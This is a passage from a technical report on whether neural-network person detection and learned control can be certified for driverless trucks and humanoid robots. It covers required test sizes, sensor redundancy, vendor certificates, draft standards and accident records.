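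These scores help a developer choose between networks, but a test for a truck needs to count missed encounters. An encounter is a miss if the truck does not begin to brake in time. The loaded truck in the earlier example needs 1.575 m to stop, so a first detection at 1.2 m is a miss, even if the network finds the person in every later image. Position errors also matter, because a misplaced box reduces the distance a machine can safely travel (*How Does Perception Affect Safety*, 2023). If the network places a person 30 cm too far away, the truck brakes 30 cm too late.

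A single missed image, however, is usually harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At ten images per second, 14 misses would take 1.4 seconds, in which a truck at 1.5 m/s travels 2.1 m. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) similarly found that the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the overall share of successful detections.

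The confidence threshold also changes the count. Wang and colleagues discard detections below a set confidence, for instance 80%, to reduce false alarms. In a safety function, this rule would make the truck ignore a person detected with 75% confidence. Wang and colleagues note that later images may correct the error, but a truck could instead brake for uncertain detections, which would cause more unnecessary stops.

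### Why video frames are not separate trials

A statistical test of person detection should treat each encounter as a trial, rather than each of the thousands of images a camera produces in an hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how an encounter relates to its images, using the example of a network that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows the network to contribute 4 failures in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the limit is 2 failures in 10,000 signs. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if enough of them contain a detection.

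Suppose the system needs to detect the sign in only six of the 12 images. If misses were independent from image to image, the network could miss the sign in 12% of images and still meet the target, because it would miss seven or more of the 12 only about 1.6 times in 10,000. But if low sun dazzles the camera for the whole approach, the network misses the sign in all 12. In the extreme case, where the network always detects a sign in all of its images or in none, the same 12% means the system misses about one sign in eight, 600 times the target.

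*How Does Perception Affect Safety* explicitly assumes that frames are independent in its formula for detecting people. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) shows how misleading this assumption can be. In its example, a laser sensor repeatedly fails to detect a car, probably because the car is distant and its black surface absorbs the beam. After three misses, the tracking software calculates an 11% probability that the car is still there if it treats the misses as independent, but 87.5% if it allows for misses that persist. A truck's tracker that assumes independence could therefore stop tracking a person in dark overalls who is still standing in front of the truck.

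A developer can try to model the dependence. *The missing link* (2021) proposes an explicit formula that links errors in single images to dangerous sequences of errors, with a different formula for each condition if necessary. Counting whole encounters is simpler, because such a formula needs its own evidence.

A test is much smaller when measured in encounters rather than images. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) calculates that a detector that misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 images of stop signs has a miss rate below 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. If those images came from only 1,000 drives past a sign, and each drive succeeded or failed as a whole, the test would have 1,000 trials. Even with no failed drives, the upper limit on the miss rate at the same confidence would be about 0.9%, more than four times the target.

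### Thirty million encounters

Suppose a truck has ten encounters an hour in which it has to stop for a person, and relies entirely on a network to detect them. Every miss counts as a dangerous failure, whether or not anyone is hurt. For a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper end of SIL 2, the miss probability p must satisfy:

10 × p ≤ 10⁻⁶, so p ≤ 10⁻⁷

To show this with 95% confidence, the network has to complete n independent encounters without a miss:

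n = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million

A network that detected people in 99.9% of encounters would fail dangerously once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the permitted rate.

At ten encounters an hour, 30 million encounters take 3 million hours, the same as the test in operating hours described earlier. Counting encounters therefore shortens the test only if the manufacturer stages them. At one encounter a minute, day and night, a single test track would need 57 years and a hundred tracks about seven months. The encounters also have to be independent, which rules out 30 million passes by the same 50 employees in the same hall.

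The tests must also be representative of what the network will see in service. Pai defines a network's failure probability as the total probability of all inputs it gets wrong, which hand-designed tests do not measure. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian brake, uses 38 simulated scenarios, including some that check that the car does not brake unnecessarily, and repeats them with all numerical values randomly varied by up to 10%. This is a sensible way to find faults, but passing every test does not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how often each scenario occurs on the road.

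A network can also meet its target in one condition but not in another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) introduces a statistical test for whether a target met in one condition also holds in another. According to the paper, the example statistical argument in ISO 21448 assumes a single environment. If a manufacturer had to show a miss rate of 10⁻⁷ separately for ten conditions, such as wet floors, night shifts and dark clothing, it would need 300 million encounters in total.

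Published results are modest compared with these numbers. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) compares ways of detecting people around an orchard robot. Its risk assessment calls for PL d or PL e, depending on how much time people spend near the robot. Detecting reflective vests with a laser sensor worked well up to 4 m. For the truck at 1.5 m/s, that range would be enough if the person stands still, but 4.5 m is needed if the person walks towards it. A camera-based network that outlines each person performed well and did better than the two laser methods that work without vests. These results don't establish how often the robot would overlook someone, so they are far from showing that it would miss only one person in ten million encounters.

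### What a second sensor saves

If two detectors watch the same area and the truck stops when either reports a person, both have to miss the person before the truck drives on. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, propose this arrangement for driverless freight trains. They conclude from the available performance data that a single channel based on a neural network cannot reach the failure rates for SIL 3. In their design, a voter signals an obstacle if either channel reports one, and uses the shorter distance if both do.

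If two detectors make independent errors, each may miss one person in about 3,200, because the probability that both miss the same person is then 10⁻⁷. Showing this miss rate takes about 9,500 encounters per detector instead of 30 million.

Common-cause failures remove most of the saving. Suppose that in 1% of the encounters where one detector misses a person, the other misses them for the same reason. Each detector can then be allowed to miss only one person in 100,000, and each test grows to 300,000 encounters. Even 1% may be optimistic for two networks. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found correlated errors in networks that perform the same vision task, at least in some cases. The errors stayed correlated when the networks had separate training data, designs and training, and even when they were trained specifically for independence.

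The manufacturer also has to show that the second detector shares at most 1% of the first one's misses. Gleirscher and colleagues require a statistical test of independence, which needs cases in which one detector has failed. For 95% confidence, the tester needs about 300 misses by the first detector, none of them shared by the second. If the first misses one person in 100,000, collecting these cases takes 30 million encounters, the same number as before. Redundancy therefore shortens the test only if the assessor accepts an engineering argument for independence or if the tester can provoke misses deliberately, for example by collecting scenes in which the camera network misses people and staging them in front of a radar. The staged scenes would have to resemble those that occur in service, which is again a matter of judgement.

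The engineering argument is stronger when the sensors use different physical principles. Radar does not depend on light or the colour of clothing, although a steel rack can hide a person from both radar and camera.

The most favourable arrangement for a truck keeps the certified scanner and uses the network only to detect people outside the scanner's plane. If one encounter in 1,000 involves such a person, the network has to act once in 100 hours, and its permitted miss probability rises to 10⁻⁴. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 encounters, or about 500 hours of staged tests at one a minute. All of them must involve people whom the scanner cannot detect, in varied postures, clothing and light. The figure of one in 1,000 also needs evidence from the site, because at one in 100 the permitted miss probability would fall to 10⁻⁵. This is still the only arrangement for which a manufacturer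 could realistically complete the tests, but they do not establish how the developer meets the requirements for systematic failures.

### Announcements and certificates

In October 2026, TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with QuantPi, a company that tests AI systems, to produce statistical evidence that certification bodies can use. QuantPi's platform tests a network without access to its parameters or training data and reports the results with confidence limits. The partners will focus first on robots and regulated industrial applications. TÜV SÜD is a notified body under the Machinery Regulation, and QuantPi's chief executive says that a notified body has formally recognised the company's evidence.

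The announcement names no certified product, and recognising a method does not certify a product. TÜV SÜD's head of machine safety refers to a path towards "future certification". The scheme could still be valuable because it provides confidence limits, which ordinary benchmark scores lack. But no platform can change the number of encounters required. Because the test is closed-box, someone else must also check whether the test scenes, or near copies of them, were in the training data.

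Simulation could supply many encounters cheaply. TÜV SÜD and Accenture (2026) presented a concept for assessing automated factories and warehouses partly with simulated evidence, and gave ISO 3691-4 as an example of the standards involved. TÜV SÜD would keep responsibility for certification. A person-detection network may recognise every simulated worker and still overlook a real one, so the simulated results need to be confirmed with a smaller set of real encounters.

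In June 2026, NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, which combines computer hardware, safety software and an inspection service (NVIDIA, 2026). Its computer, IGX Thor, includes a separate safety processor that NVIDIA describes as capable of SIL 3. That rating does not cover errors made by a neural network running on the main processor.

In NVIDIA's trailer example, cameras mounted in the building watch the loading area, and a neural network detects and tracks people and the forklift. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the network detects no workers in the loading area, a program on the safety processor mutes the forklift's own protective functions. The program reactivates them when someone enters. A second component, the Safety AI Monitor, checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, and its alarm also reactivates the protective functions.

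The network must be much more reliable in this design than if it only supplemented the scanner. If an additional camera misses a person, the scanner may still stop the truck, but a network that mutes the scanner removes that protection when it misses someone. The Safety AI Monitor would not help if the image looked ordinary. Another component forwards only events that reach a high confidence threshold and discards those that arrive late. Dropping a report that the area is clear is safe, but dropping a report that a worker has entered is dangerous unless the program assumes the area is occupied whenever current information is missing. Developers can change this logic, so an assessor would have to examine each installation.

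According to NVIDIA, TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer-loading safety concept. In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor, the Halos software and the sensor connection for "certification readiness". NVIDIA runs an accredited laboratory that checks whether customers have integrated its products correctly and issues an inspection certificate, which the customer then takes to an independent body for final certification. FORT Robotics (2026), which builds on the same design, calls its version "safety-certifiable", which does not mean that it has been certified.

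Agility, the maker of the humanoid robot Digit, is the first company to use parts of Halos, and is building IGX Thor and the Halos software into its own system for detecting people. NVIDIA's laboratory is to inspect Digit's safety software and AI components against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469 before final third-party certification. In an earlier release on Business Wire, Agility described a safety controller for functions at PL d and an emergency stop, neither of which detects people. OODA Loop reports that the company had a laboratory prototype of a Digit that can work close to people, and was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027. Current Digits work in cages or separate zones because they cannot yet detect people, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*. If so, Digit's safety record so far depends on keeping people out and provides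 no evidence about learned detection.

A certificate under an AI safety standard can also cover a product that does not detect people. SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports the first semiconductor product certified under ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles. The product is a Synopsys module that encrypts and authenticates network data, which may protect a camera signal from tampering.

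### Whether AI may be responsible for the stop

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* accepts AI for navigation and route planning but not for any decision that protects workers. It argues mainly that an AI-based safety system has no true fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation. This argument is strong because a scanner with a broken laser can detect its own fault and stop the truck, whereas a network that overlooks a person reports a clear aisle with no sign of a fault. The article's comparison of such errors to a chatbot's invented answers is less convincing, because a detector with fixed weights does not compose text and a manufacturer can test it repeatedly on the same scenes.

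The article requires a safety system that works independently of the navigation AI and follows defined, verifiable logic. A separate detection network with its own cameras and computer could meet the first requirement, but no large network can currently meet the second. Someone who requires only independence could therefore accept learned detection.

The opposing position is that evidence should be graded in the same way as risk. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German ExamAI project, suggests extending the tables in IEC 61508 with development steps for particular kinds of AI and a set of measures for each SIL. At a given SIL, these measures should be as effective for AI as traditional measures are for programmed software.

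Pai's account of aviation partly supports this position. Aviation guidelines deliberately set no failure probability for conventional software and rely on a rigorous development process. The machinery standards treat software in much the same way, so demanding 30 million encounters from a network holds it to a test that no braking program has had to pass. The counterargument is that reviewers cannot trace a network to its requirements as they can a braking program, so the safety argument has to rest mostly on statistics. ExamAI's tables would need measures with proven effectiveness, and for deep networks that evidence is still limited.

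Without learned detection, a person who leans out above the scanner's plane is unprotected unless the operator fences the aisle, slows the truck or fits a three-dimensional sensor. These measures are preferable where they are practical. Elsewhere, a network that can only add stops is easy to defend, as long as the certified scanner stays active with its full protective field. If the network can mute the scanner, the stop depends on the network, and neither the published tests nor the certificates issued so far justify that. For the trailer, a fence and an interlocked gate around the loading area would remove the need for a network to establish that nobody is inside, but workers would lose free access while the forklift is loading.

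## Certified products, feasibility studies and accident records

Companies already sell driverless trucks and robots that combine learned software with certified safety functions. Readers can check which parts an assessor has examined in the products' certificates and manuals.

### A pallet truck with a learned pallet detector

The MiR1200 Pallet Jack is a driverless pallet truck from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). It carries up to 1,200 kg, drives at up to 1.5 m/s and lifts its forks to 1.12 m. It finds pallets with a learned detector, which MiR trained on more than 1.2 million real and synthetic images, according to the launch announcement, RoboticsTomorrow's *MiR1200 Pallet Jack* (2024).

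Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR1200 Pallet Jack Specifications* (2025) list three safety laser scanners that detect people all around the truck, five 3D cameras for pallets and obstacles, and a 3D laser sensor for obstacles. If the learned detector mistakes a crouching person for a pallet, the scanners should still stop the truck. The list alone does not prove that the scanners work independently of the detector, because that also depends on the sensors' wiring and software.

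In the launch announcement, the company claims that the truck complies with ISO 3691-4. The specifications describe the design only as "based on principles in" several standards, including the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4. Neither document is a certificate. MiR's *Product presentation* also classifies the truck as partly completed machinery, which must be integrated into a complete system before use. Under the Machinery Directive, the company that completes the system assesses the whole system and affixes the CE mark.

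The specifications contain the kind of assumptions the earlier stopping calculations depended on. The floor must be clean and dry, with a friction coefficient between 0.60 and 0.80, and a fully loaded truck may not drive on any slope. The 3% slope in the earlier example would therefore be outside the permitted use.

The pallet type is another assumption. As delivered, the truck handles only EPAL 1 pallets with up to 50 mm of overhang on each side, and it can be set up for only one load type at a time (MiR's *Pallet and payload specifications*). The operator has to load the scanner configuration that matches the pallet. An EPAL 3 pallet is 200 mm wider, so it would stick out 100 mm on each side, twice the permitted overhang. If the learned detector accepted one by mistake, the truck would drive off with protective fields too narrow for its load. The detector, which has no safety grade, could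 therefore weaken the protective stop unless a separate check or the operator keeps the wrong pallets away.

MiR publishes grades for the individual safety functions of one of its robots in MiR's *Safety functions overview*. These are the ones most relevant to a collision:

| Safety function | PL | PFH |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | d | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Overspeed detection | c | 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Speed monitoring while the protective fields are muted | d | 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ |
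| Field switching | d | 4.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Detection of people | d | 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ |

The dangerous failure rate for detecting people is nearly three quarters of the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 100 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year would have one such failure about every 2.7 years. The protective stop also needs the right field, so an assessor might add the rate for field switching, which brings the total to 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, slightly above the limit. The two functions probably share components, which this sum counts twice, so the true total may be within the limit.

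A PFH of 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ is low enough for PL d, but MiR claims only PL c for overspeed detection because a performance level also depends on factors such as architecture and software. If only overspeed detection keeps the robot at a speed its protective fields allow for, the stop relies partly on a PL c function.

The robot detects people except when it mutes its protective fields, and while they are muted it may drive at no more than 0.3 m/s. When a truck mutes its fields to drive up to a pallet, the scanners no longer stop it for someone beside the pallet, so a learned pallet detector affects safety more than it does during normal driving.

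### What four certificates cover

Independent bodies have certified a series of mobile robots from the Taiwanese company FARobot (I-Connect007, *FARobot Receives Taiwan's First EN ISO 3691-4 Certification for AMRs*), a robot arm (Mantis Robotics company announcement, *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849*, 2026), an ultrasonic sensor (exida certificate, *EC Type-Examination Certificate*, 2026) and parts of other MiR robots (The Robot Report, *MiR AMRs receive 13 safety certifications from TÜV Rheinland*, 2023).

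| Product | Issuer | Standards | Grade | Learned component in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 safety functions of the MiR600 and MiR1350 mobile robots | TÜV Rheinland | ISO 13849-1 | Not reported | None listed |
| FARobot SMR mobile robots | TÜV Rheinland | EN ISO 3691-4:2020 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mantis MR-1 robot arm | SGS Fimko | ISO 10218-1, ISO 13849-1 | PL d | Not reported |
| Sonair ADAR ultrasonic sensor | exida | IEC 61508, ISO 13849, IEC 61496-1 | SIL 2 capable, PL d | None named |

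MiR's 13 functions include the emergency stop, overspeed detection, field switching and detection of people. Navigation is not among them, so the certification is not evidence of how well the robots choose their routes. Of the four certificates, only FARobot's is for ISO 3691-4, and it refers to the 2020 edition, which ISO replaced in 2023.

The Mantis MR-1 is an arm with a reach of 900 mm and a top speed of 10 m/s, intended to work without a fence. It detects approaching objects by measuring distances and adjusts its speed. At full speed, the arm could cross its reach in 0.09 seconds, so it has to slow down well before anyone comes within reach. Mantis Robotics reports that all of the arm's safety functions have PL d, and credits "Physical AI" with making the arm both fast and safe. The announcement does not specify whether any learned software is part of a certified function, and it includes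 neither a PFH nor a stopping distance. ISO 10218-1 covers only the robot as a product, so whoever installs it must still assess the finished workplace.

### Checking the ultrasonic sensor's certificate

Sonair's certificate is detailed enough to check the company's claims. The sensor uses sound to detect people and objects in three dimensions, including people who lean out above a laser scanner's plane. The safety function rated in the certificate requires the machine to enter or maintain a safe state when something larger than the sensor's detection capability is in a protective zone.

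Its failure rates are consistent with the grade. exida expects 2,951 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours, or about one every 39 years for a single sensor. Self-tests detect 2,801 of them (95%), and the remaining 150 give a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If this sensor replaces the laser scanner in the earlier sum, the total for the sensor, controller and contactors is 1.62 × 10⁻⁷, well within SIL 2. If a truck needs several sensors to watch one zone, their PFHs add up. Six sensors would still fit within the limit of 10⁻⁶, but a seventh would exceed it.

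The certificate requires this calculation for the complete safety function, so fitting the sensor does not by itself give a truck PL d. It also lists one hardware and one software version, and a manufacturer who retrained a neural network every week would find it very hard to keep to such a certificate.

The tests are particularly relevant to learned detection. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, told Wessling (2026) in *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* that IEC 61496 defines detection capability in optical terms, using test pieces of a given diameter. Ultrasonic detection depends instead on an object's acoustic reflectivity and cross-section. Sonair therefore used IEC 62998, a newer standard that does not assume a particular sensing technology, to define what the sensor must detect and how to prove that it does.

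An assessor can thus accept a new kind of sensor when no existing test fits it. A developer of a person-detection network could try the same route, but would have no equivalent of acoustic reflectivity to test. No short list of physical properties determines whether a network recognises a person, so a few well-chosen test pieces cannot represent everyone it might have to detect.

All About Industries also quotes Sandven as claiming that the sensor independently verifies "that the space around the robot is safe". The certificate supports the narrower claim that the sensor detects objects above a certain size within a zone. An empty zone can still be dangerous if, for example, the truck's load is about to fall into it.

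### The next edition of ISO 3691-4

A certificate under the next edition of ISO 3691-4 may not cover a learned policy either. The scope of ISO's 2026 draft includes driverless trucks at any level of autonomy but excludes significant hazards related to "self-evolving behaviour or logic (e.g, artificial intelligence)". This wording resembles the Machinery Regulation's and leaves the same doubt about whether it applies to frozen networks, although the example of artificial intelligence in general suggests a broad exclusion.

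DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), the German edition of the draft, lists in its contents an annex that relates the standard to the Machinery Regulation. If the EU cites a final text that keeps this exclusion, a manufacturer could use the standard for the brakes and the scanner but would need a separate argument for hazards created by AI.

Another annex contains requirements for muting protective devices through a combination of truck signals, with headings for localisation, object identification and object detection. A manufacturer might want to use a learned pallet detector for one of these signals, which would make the detector part of a safety function even though the standard does not itself cover the hazards of AI.

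### How ready the larger models are

The certified products use learning for limited tasks, if at all. General-purpose robot models, such as the vision-language-action policies described earlier, are further from industrial use. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assesses 324 models that can control a robot's handling of objects. It rates every model on each of 149 criteria, a total of 48,276 decisions. The criteria are derived from industrial requirements such as safety, response time, perception and the cost of integration. Two of the three authors work at Siemens.

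Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and each tended to do well in only a few areas. A language model helped decide which criteria each model met, and the researchers checked the method against expert judgement. They describe the method as conservative, so it may have marked down models whose developers did not document a feature. The survey measures readiness for industry in general, so a high score would not have been a safety rating. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a manufacturer could soon use one of these models in a safety function.

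### A humanoid that has to balance while it stops

All of the certified mobile machines so far can stop by cutting the power. Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied a Unitree G1 humanoid that walks between two workstations on a conveyor and moves a one-inch cube. But if a safety controller cut the power mid-step, the robot would fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine reaches its safe state when it loses power and stays there without further control. A humanoid's safe state is standing still and balanced, which continuously requires power, working sensors and a working controller.

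The researchers built a conventional stop chain around the robot to find the limits of the usual methods. The conveyor encloses most of the 3 m by 1.5 m workspace, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks the beam or presses the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sends a stop message by radio. It uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds sequence numbers, checksums and a time limit to each message so that the receiver can detect lost, altered or late messages. A program on the robot's own computer receives the message and commands Unitree's walking policy to stand still. The robot may move again only after someone resets the system.

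The established standards cover this chain up to the message that leaves the safety controller. After that, the radio link, an ordinary Linux computer and a proprietary walking policy replace the two contactors of the earlier Siemens example, and nobody has established a PFH for this part. In Simplex terms, the humanoid has no separate fallback controller, because the stop relies on the same unverified policy that was walking the robot. Better sensors or a better safety controller would not remove that dependence.

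The time from an intrusion to a standstill consists of six parts:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configuration |
| Safety controller evaluates it | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio link delivers the message | 30–39 ms, with a time limit of 192 ms | Measurement and configuration |
| Robot's computer processes it | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
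| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Video measurement |

The largest values add up to 1.12 seconds, which Ding and colleagues round to a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. This sum includes the longest measured radio delay, 39 ms. If a message is lost, however, the robot may not react until the 192 ms time limit expires, which raises the total to 1.27 seconds. The longer figure is appropriate for certification because the system permits that delay.

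The difference affects how far the light curtain must be from the hazard. At the ISO 13855 walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 1.8 m in 1.12 seconds and 2.0 m in 1.27 seconds. The curtain must be at least that far away, plus an allowance for its resolution, which takes up a lot of space in a workplace of this size. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, so the researchers restrict its route and speed.

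The researchers tested connection failures in four ways while the robot was moving. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never fell. The slowest stop fits the total of 1.27 seconds better than 1.1 seconds.

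Twelve successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a fall in up to 22% of such stops. Timing also matters, because a robot with both feet on the ground can stop quickly, but in the middle of a step it first has to put its foot down in the right place, and braking too hard can make it fall. A useful test would therefore interrupt the robot at many random moments. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends this for industrial robots in general. Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials for each scenario, including intrusions while the robot walks, picks up the cube and puts it down. They leave the full stopping-distance curve and the reliability results, such as the rate of unnecessary stops, to a later study.

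They claim neither PL e nor SIL 3 for the complete system, although the external chain uses parts capable of those grades, and they give no PFH for the robot's side of the system. They have not recalculated the PFH for the devices in their own cell. They do not count the program that receives the message as certified, because it runs on a computer without a safety rating. They also exclude the robot's obstacle detection from the safety argument, since nobody has established its performance level or independence. The type of stop is also unverified.

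For now, they suggest limiting the robot's walking speed and the number of stops, and using physical measures against falls. A learned monitor like the one described earlier, which predicts whether the robot can still stop safely, might reduce the remaining risk. But Ding and colleagues point out that it would not provide the missing PFH.

Wheeled trucks mostly avoid this problem. The 2026 draft of ISO 3691-4 covers only trucks with at least three wheels that "remain stable in the absence of power". A humanoid or a robot that balances on two wheels would need a different standard.

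### Trucks with a raised load

A truck with raised forks is between the two cases. It stands safely without power, but may tip over if it brakes hard to a stop. In the simple model used earlier for curves, a braking truck starts to tip forwards when its deceleration exceeds g × b/h, where b is now the horizontal distance from the centre of gravity to the front axle and h is still the height of the centre of gravity.

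Suppose b is 0.6 m and the brakes decelerate the truck at 3 m/s². With the load lowered and h at 0.8 m, the rear wheels would stay on the ground at up to 7.4 m/s². With the load raised and h at 2 m, the limit is 2.9 m/s², so the brakes would lift the rear wheels.

The manufacturer has two main solutions. It can make the truck brake more gently by keeping the drive powered and controlling the deceleration. The stop then depends on a working controller, as it does for the humanoid, but the truck needs the controller only until it stands still. The manufacturer can also limit the speed while the forks are up. Below about 1.3 m/s, the truck in this example does not have enough kinetic energy to tip all the way over, even if its wheels stop instantly. The load could still slide off, so the speed limit may have to be much lower.

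Limiting speed is easier to certify because the protective stop can remain a simple power cut, but the function described earlier that limits speed according to fork height needs a grade. TÜV Rheinland's list for the MiR600 and MiR1350 includes monitoring the pallet lift's position, so functions that measure a lift's position already have certificates.

### Tests of an automated forklift

Stopping tests on working vehicles are more realistic than these calculations. For the EU project AWARD, Kivikangas, Koskinen and colleagues tested an automated forklift and three larger transport vehicles at a proving ground in Austria (*Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report*, 2024). "SOTIF" refers to hazards that arise without any fault, which ISO 21448 covers. The vehicles drove predefined routes past stationary and moving obstacles, in weather that included artificial rain of up to 100 mm per hour. The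 testers set the success criteria in advance and repeated each scenario about 20 times.

Testing every combination of conditions would have required millions of scenarios, so the team rated conditions by severity and exposure and chose the most critical combinations. They simulated some scenarios that were too dangerous or impractical to stage. They concluded that the vehicles needed improvements and more testing, and made recommendations on sensors, brake control and safety margins. All four vehicles went on to internal tests with a safety driver on board. Where a problem could not be solved in time, measures at the site, such as access control, had to compensate for it.

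Even if a vehicle passes all 20 runs of a scenario, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Tests of this size are good at finding faults, and these found some, but they cannot show that failures are rare. These tests also provide little evidence about learned driving, since the vehicles followed fixed routes.

### What accident records contain

Accident records cover far more operating hours than any test. In a 2023 paper in the American Journal of Industrial Medicine, Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 deaths involving robots in the national census of fatal work injuries from 1992 to 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths, which leaves about seven for all other types combined, including mobile robots. In most cases the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

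Non-fatal injuries are more common. In a 2024 study in Applied Ergonomics, Nathan Sanders and colleagues analysed the severe injury reports that US employers submit to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Mobile robots were involved in 23 of these accidents, which caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. Accidents with stationary robots more often resulted in finger amputations.

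The leg and foot injuries are expected when a low vehicle hits or runs over someone, and they are a reason to take the protective field near the floor seriously. But neither study distinguishes learned from conventional control, or a protective stop that failed from one that worked too late, so none of these accidents can be attributed to a learned policy or a failed runtime monitor. Most also happened before learned driving policies were available for trucks, so the absence of such policies from the records is not evidence that they are safe.

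The records are incomplete as well. OSHA requires these reports only for amputations, the loss of an eye and injuries that lead to a hospital stay, so bruised ankles and near misses do not appear. The federal data also leave out many employers in states that run their own safety programmes.

The most serious gap is exposure, because nobody can turn 23 accidents into a rate without knowing how many hours the robots operated. If an average of 1,000 mobile robots had each worked 4,000 hours a year for those eight years, the rate would be 7 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. With 10,000 robots, it would be 7 × 10⁻⁸. Neither figure is directly comparable with a PFH, which is the hourly rate of dangerous failures of a safety function, whether or not anyone is hurt.

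Comparing trucks that have learned controllers with conventional trucks would also require knowing how often each kind encounters people. A manufacturer might introduce trucks with learned controllers first in quiet, well-fenced warehouses, where they would have fewer accidents even if they drove worse.

Better logs would at least settle the cause of individual accidents. The AWARD vehicles recorded their position, their speed, the speed that the navigation software commanded, any emergency stop and the nearest object in the monitored safety zone, up to 100 times a second. If a truck hits someone at a junction and its log contains a command to accelerate but no object in the safety zone, the policy created the danger and the sensor missed the person. If the log records an object two metres ahead but no drop in speed, the fault lies in the safety controller or the brakes. An investigator would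 also need to know which version of the policy was driving and which protective field was active.
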